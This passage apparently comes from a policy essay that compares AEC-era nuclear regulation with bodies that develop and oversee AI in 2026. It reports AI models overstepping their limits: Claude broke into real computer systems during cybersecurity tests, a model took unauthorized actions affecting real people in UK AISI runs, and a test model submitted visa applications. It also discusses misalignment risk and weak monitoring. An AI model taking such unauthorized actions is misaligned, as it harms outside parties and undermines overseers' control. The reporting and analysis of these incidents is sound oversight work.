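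This was quick for an industry used to waiting a decade. The Department of Energy (2026) called it a "shining example" of what regulatory reform can do. Oklo also gave some credit to regulators who worked closely with developers and suppliers.

The reactors are not yet power plants, however. At least the first four were zero-power tests, which sustain a chain reaction but produce almost no heat, and Groves is a low-power reactor for research on isotope production. A reactor that has been running at 100 watts has about 7 watts of decay heat when it shuts down, compared with about 190 million watts at Indian Point II. It also builds up very few fission products. The tests therefore show a lot about how fast a small company can build and fuel a reactor, but very little about loss of coolant or a core melt. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) wrote in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*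 that the hard part was still to come.

Small reactors can be dangerous to the people who work on them. In January 1961, a worker at the AEC's Idaho site pulled a control rod too far out of a small Army reactor called SL-1. The resulting power surge killed all three men on duty.

### From a government test to an NRC license

Under Executive Order 14300, when the NRC approved designs that the Department of Energy or the military had tested, it was to consider "solely" the risks from their new uses, without reviewing again the risks those agencies had already addressed. Read literally, this would have let the developer's approval replace much of the regulator's.

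The final rule of October 2026 is more cautious. Companies can cite an earlier authorization as evidence that their safety features work. But they must explain how it meets the NRC's own requirements and address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the earlier review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 sets of comments and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. The rule was the first major change to the reactor rules that the NRC completed under the order.

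The NRC would be foolish to ignore good test data. The risk is that the staff, with 18 months to finish, will treat the department's authorization as settling questions that a zero-power test did not examine. The agency can check because it has its own research office, which Harold Price's regulators lacked, but how often it does so will depend on the people and time available.

### Did caution stop construction?

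The administration's main evidence is a count of reactors. According to Executive Order 14300, the government approved 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later finished, but only two of the reactors it has approved since then have entered commercial operation. However, utilities ordered no reactors for three decades after 1978, partly for economic reasons, so the NRC had very few new plants to license.

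The order also accuses the NRC of drawing out reviews to "maximize fees." Congress sets the agency's budget and requires it to recover nearly all of it in fees, so a slow review does not make the NRC richer. A slow review can still ruin a small company, and this is the stronger part of the administration's case. A deadline gives a regulator a reason to consider what companies like NuScale spend on their applications. It has little incentive to do so if it faces no penalty for taking another year.

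The critics include former heads of the NRC. Gregory Jaczko, its chairman from 2009 to 2012, called the orders of May 2025 a "guillotine" for the country's nuclear safety system. Allison Macfarlane, who succeeded him, had warned three months earlier that White House review was an assault on the regulator's independence. Hanson criticized the Department of Energy for relaxing its safety rules in secret, which he thought would deprive nuclear power of the public trust it needed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC.

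Nieh rejected this when Murphy asked about it. He said the NRC followed the administration's general policies like any other agency but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions." He also promised not to approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline. The October rule on government-tested designs is some evidence for his view, because it requires more of applicants than the president's order suggested. But a chairman the president can dismiss would probably say the same thing whether or not he felt free to refuse the president.

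### What has returned and what has not

| Under the AEC | In December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One agency developed civilian reactors and approved them | True again of the pilot reactors at the Department of Energy. Commercial plants still need an NRC license |
| The same commissioners were responsible for both duties | No. The department and the NRC have separate leaders and staff |
| The developers controlled safety research | No. The NRC has its own research office, though it may rely more on the department's tests |
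| The industry saw safety documents before the public did | It happened again with the department's rewritten orders |
| Politicians who wanted more reactors could block a safety rule | Yes, through White House review. The Joint Committee once had this power |
| Critics had few legal ways to get information | No. They can use the Freedom of Information Act, though the NRC's hearings will be faster |

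The critics' comparison with the AEC fits the Department of Energy better than it fits the NRC. The department now promotes a group of private reactors, sets their safety rules and decides whether they can start. The program is still small, and its reactors contain a tiny fraction of the radioactivity in a large power plant. If the department starts authorizing reactors that run for years at full power, it will be both promoting and regulating reactors that could have much more serious accidents.

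The NRC has lost some of its protection from a president who wants reactors built quickly, though it does not have the AEC's duty to build them. The AEC's regulators faced similar pressure from inside their own agency, because their commissioners also wanted reactors built quickly. The pressure on the NRC now comes mostly from the White House, and a separate budget and staff can do little to stop it.

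## Bodies that would both develop and oversee artificial intelligence, 2023–2026

The AEC owned the fuel, the laboratories and the secrets of nuclear technology. No government agency controls artificial intelligence to that degree, because private companies build the most capable systems and understand them best. But advisers and researchers have proposed national and international projects to build advanced AI under public control. Two American departments already both promote AI and test it for dangers, and companies publish judgments about the safety of their own models.

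Five questions help compare these bodies with the AEC. Who decides whether a safety finding gets published? Who controls the safety research? How much of the money and staff goes to oversight? Who oversees the body itself? What are outsiders allowed to see?

### A single national project

In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest military priority for their supplies. The recommendation did not mention a regulator or safety reviews, so it left all five questions open. The program would rely on contractors, as the AEC did, and the agency paying them for fast results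 would also be the obvious one to judge whether those results were safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected one by 2027 or 2028 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He argued that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that private chief executives should not command a decisive military technology. These are good reasons for government control of dangerous knowledge, but they do not justify having the people who build the technology also judge its safety.

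Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that merging western AGI projects would concentrate too much power in one organization, and doubted that it would reliably improve security or slow the race with China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival countries would notice an AI Manhattan Project and might sabotage it.

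If the country had only one AI project, it would also lose its best source of second opinions on safety. Today a researcher who disagrees with one company's safety judgment can take a job at another. The AEC's critics had fewer choices because the agency employed or funded so much of their field.

### A laboratory joined to an international regulator

The strongest argument for combining the duties predates the AEC. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the State Department, led by David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman, wrote a plan for the international control of atomic energy. They thought inspectors alone would fail. They proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants and do its own research, because they thought only people at the front of the field would recognize a new danger or a hidden violation. They also doubted that good scientists would stay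 in a job that was only police work. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that the support may be shallow. They also expected secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful role.

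In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which goes nearly as far as the 1946 plan. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so. The consortium would be highly secure and focused on safety. A monopoly would end the race between developers, which is the main pressure on them to lower their safety standards.

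The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would do its own safety research and hold nearly all the evidence about its own models. Its member governments would supervise it while sharing the benefits of its work, a conflict of interest much like that of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wanted the reactors it oversaw. Outsiders would see very little, and no other laboratory could legally repeat its experiments.

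Other proposals separate development from oversight. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, described four possible bodies, one each for scientific consensus, standards, access to the technology and safety research. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and different coauthors, also included an international laboratory but added a separate safety commission and a tribunal.

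OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under its statute, the IAEA both promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Its conflict is milder than the AEC's because it neither builds nor licenses reactors, but anyone who copies it should decide whether to copy both duties.

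### The Commerce Department

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software for foreign buyers, and the government supports the ones it chooses. The department also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal center that tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and told it to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, so the testing center also has some promotional work.

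In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. The findings may well be right, but they were useful to anyone selling American AI abroad. Outsiders will learn more about the center's independence from how it handles faults in an American model that the department is trying to export. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published test results on two American models in late 2024, before the export program existed.

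Three proposals before Congress would give the department much more power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a new AI regulator inside Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
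| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could stop the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. The secretary also runs the export program, so one person would be responsible for both selling American AI abroad and holding back what might be the best American product. The AEC's five commissioners faced the same conflict because they were responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear reactors.

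The choice can be defended because CAISI already has people who can test these models, and Commerce, which also enforces export controls on advanced chips, is used to refusing sales. The three proposals also would not override stronger state laws. In the early 1970s, by contrast, federal courts stopped Minnesota from enforcing stricter radiation limits than the AEC's, so a state could not make up for a lenient federal regulator.

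More committees of Congress are also watching than in the AEC's time. The AEC had to satisfy only one, which shared its goals. Hashim and colleagues report that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, as lawmakers investigate whether Nvidia's chips were diverted to China.

### The White House task force

For now the administration relies mainly on agreements with companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The chief executives who signed the industry accord in September 2026 pledged, among other things, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is legally nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First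 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force carries out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and a defense official is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's first official meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new rules. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

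In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). However, auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Clayton wrote that same week that cooperation was essential to both "commercial leadership" and national security. His task force therefore has two aims, like the AEC, but no statute establishes which comes first.

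### The Energy Department

The Energy Department inherited most of the AEC's laboratories. In November 2025 President Trump gave it the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and use it to train AI models and agents to speed up research. That December it signed agreements for help from 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

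The department also tests other developers' models. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This is probably the best example of work only a combined agency can do, because the correct answers are classified and few people outside the weapons program know them. Much of what the testers learn is "restricted data" under the 1946 law, so they can warn the company without telling the public.

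In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. Those who refused could be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would then be judging its own partners in the Genesis Mission, as the AEC judged Walker Cisler's reactor while paying for part of its research.

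The order that created the mission sets rules for cybersecurity and for who may use the platform, and requires a yearly report to the president on progress and results. It does not reserve a share of the money for independent safety reviews. That omission would matter much more if the department moved from specialized tools for scientists to training general systems as capable as the companies' best.

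### Companies that judge their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly assesses how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that known misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals the developers did not intend, will probably do little harm. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment.

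Anthropic also disclosed that filters against bioweapons questions had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company rated the risk from misalignment higher than it had in February. The AEC seldom volunteered such information about its own failures.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that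 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers read an internal version that included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, like a member of Congress in 1965 who had only Glenn Seaborg's letter about the accident study.

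Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. In 1966, by contrast, the AEC's commissioners persuaded their own safety committee to hold back its letter on core melts. However, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so the company had selected all the evidence.

Anthropic gave METR much better access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

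METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic did redact, removing most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could at least see that evidence was missing and whether it mattered, whereas in 1965 the AEC told David Pesonen that no new report existed.

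*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of the speedup from AI. The public version put it at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate close to two sound as if it were clearly below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

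In October Anthropic began giving staff of METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that six people received the access and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

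Critics doubt that this is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious. Unlike the NRC, which can enter a nuclear plant over its owner's objections, METR has no power to enter Anthropic without the company's consent.

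An outside reviewer working at a company's invitation can still improve the company's own checks. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, before METR had read any transcripts, Anthropic's staff were collecting them for METR and discovered a set they had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

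Government testers also need oversight. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute published a report on the incident that August and has since changed the practice.

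Anthropic also tries to influence the law that would bind it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. He considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder for the government to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Companies are entitled to lobby, but Congress would be unwise to rely on a developer for both its understanding of the risks and the text of the law.

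### The five questions

| Question | AEC | Commerce Department | Energy Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a safety finding is published? | The commissioners | The department | The department, but weapons information is secret by law | The company. METR can publish its conclusions but not all its evidence |
| Who controls safety research? | Mostly the reactor developers | CAISI runs its own tests, but needs the companies' cooperation | The department that trains the models | The company |
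| What share goes to oversight? | 3.8 percent of spending on civilian reactors and regulation in 1969, and 14 percent in 1974 | Up to $10 million for the testing institute in 2024, against several hundred million for promoting exports of all kinds | No share set aside in the Genesis order | About two and a half full-time METR staff on the largest outside review, in a company with thousands of employees |
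| Who oversees the overseer? | The president and one friendly committee of Congress | The president, several committees and the courts | The president, several committees and the courts | The company's board, with some pressure from the White House |
| What may outsiders see? | License applications, but at first no expert opinions on them | Published tests, and papers released under the Freedom of Information Act | Unclassified work, and papers released under the same act | Whatever the company chooses to publish or lets METR publish |

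The staffing figures are only roughly comparable. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, and the AEC's developers did serious safety research too. In both cases, the people who want to build the technology also decide which safety questions are funded.

### A secret with a security reason

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings, did not publish their methods, and consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when."

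Here secrecy can protect the public in a way that it could not in 1965. Nobody could have used Brookhaven's figures to melt a reactor, but a criminal who learned how to break a widely used code could begin stealing data. The companies and the government also gave the public useful advice, urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes that do not have the same weaknesses and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Seaborg's letter gave people who lived near reactors nothing they could act on. Most of the reason for secrecy will also be gone once everyone has switched to the new codes. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

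But officials were also worried about public reaction. The statement followed a week of confusing warnings in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to ease fears. One official told people they did not need to hoard food. Calming a panic is a proper job for a government, but it was also one of the motives behind the AEC's 1965 decision. Readers cannot tell which details the companies had to withhold for security reasons.

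The exact dates of the discoveries, for example, might help a rival work out how hard the problem was, or might show that someone waited too long to give a warning. The companies did not name any outside cryptographer who had checked the findings. A trusted reviewer with full access could have confirmed, without publishing the attack, that the danger was real and the delay reasonable.

### Do overseers need to build?

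The companies have their own version of the 1946 argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei defended what he calls a "race to the top," where a responsible developer raises standards for the whole industry. He wrote that this works far better if the company is "at the frontier." He listed measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California safety law.

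This argument has some merit. The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so an overseer without access to such models could hardly have made them. Customers and rivals also pay more attention to a leading company. But the same argument would justify almost any increase in speed, because a company that slows down may lose the position that makes its caution influential. The AEC's leaders could have given the same reason for hurrying the Lagoona Beach reactor, since they wanted the world to adopt American designs under American rules.

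METR's work suggests that overseers need access more than they need models of their own. Its staff did not build Claude, and in the review of research speed they reached useful conclusions from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. The AEC's regulators worked in the same agency as the reactor developers but often had less access, because Milton Shaw decided which experiments to run. Research on other agencies likewise suggests that sharing an organization helps only if its parts work together.

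The NRC is a third model. It has its own researchers and a legal right to enter developers' facilities, but it does not promote the technology it oversees. The SAFE AI Act would come close to this model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. The model might not be enough for secrets such as weapons designs, where the only experts work for the builder. In those cases, a single agency may have to both develop and oversee the technology, and it would then matter who outside the agency can read the results.

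### Where reactors are a poor guide

AI has many private developers, which both helps and hurts oversight compared with the AEC. Competitors can check each other's work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by accident when they independently found the cryptographic weaknesses. But each fears falling behind, and none has to answer Freedom of Information requests, so a developer in 2026 has more legal freedom to hide an embarrassing study than the AEC had after 1966.

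AI also changes much faster than reactors did, so even honest and complete publication can come too late to matter. The drafts of the 1965 update stayed unpublished for eight years, but most of their content was still relevant when they came out because reactors had changed so little. METR's October review appeared 97 days after Anthropic assessed its models in July. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, the company would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in about three years.

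There is also less evidence to publish about AI risk than there was about reactor risk. Kenneth Downes could start from a known quantity of radioactive material and calculate where it might go. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check. She concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on private judgment. On her view, AI needs open evidence more than reactors did, because outsiders would have to help invent the methods for measuring risk.

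The most important difference is the reason for secrecy. The officials who held back the 1965 update feared public reaction, not spies or saboteurs. Their example is therefore a weak argument for publishing an attack on the world's encryption, but it more closely resembles a company leaving out examples of its own weak monitoring. Anthropic's redactions in November fall between the two. Publishing details that help a competitor go faster could make everyone less safe, but withholding them also protects the company's lead.
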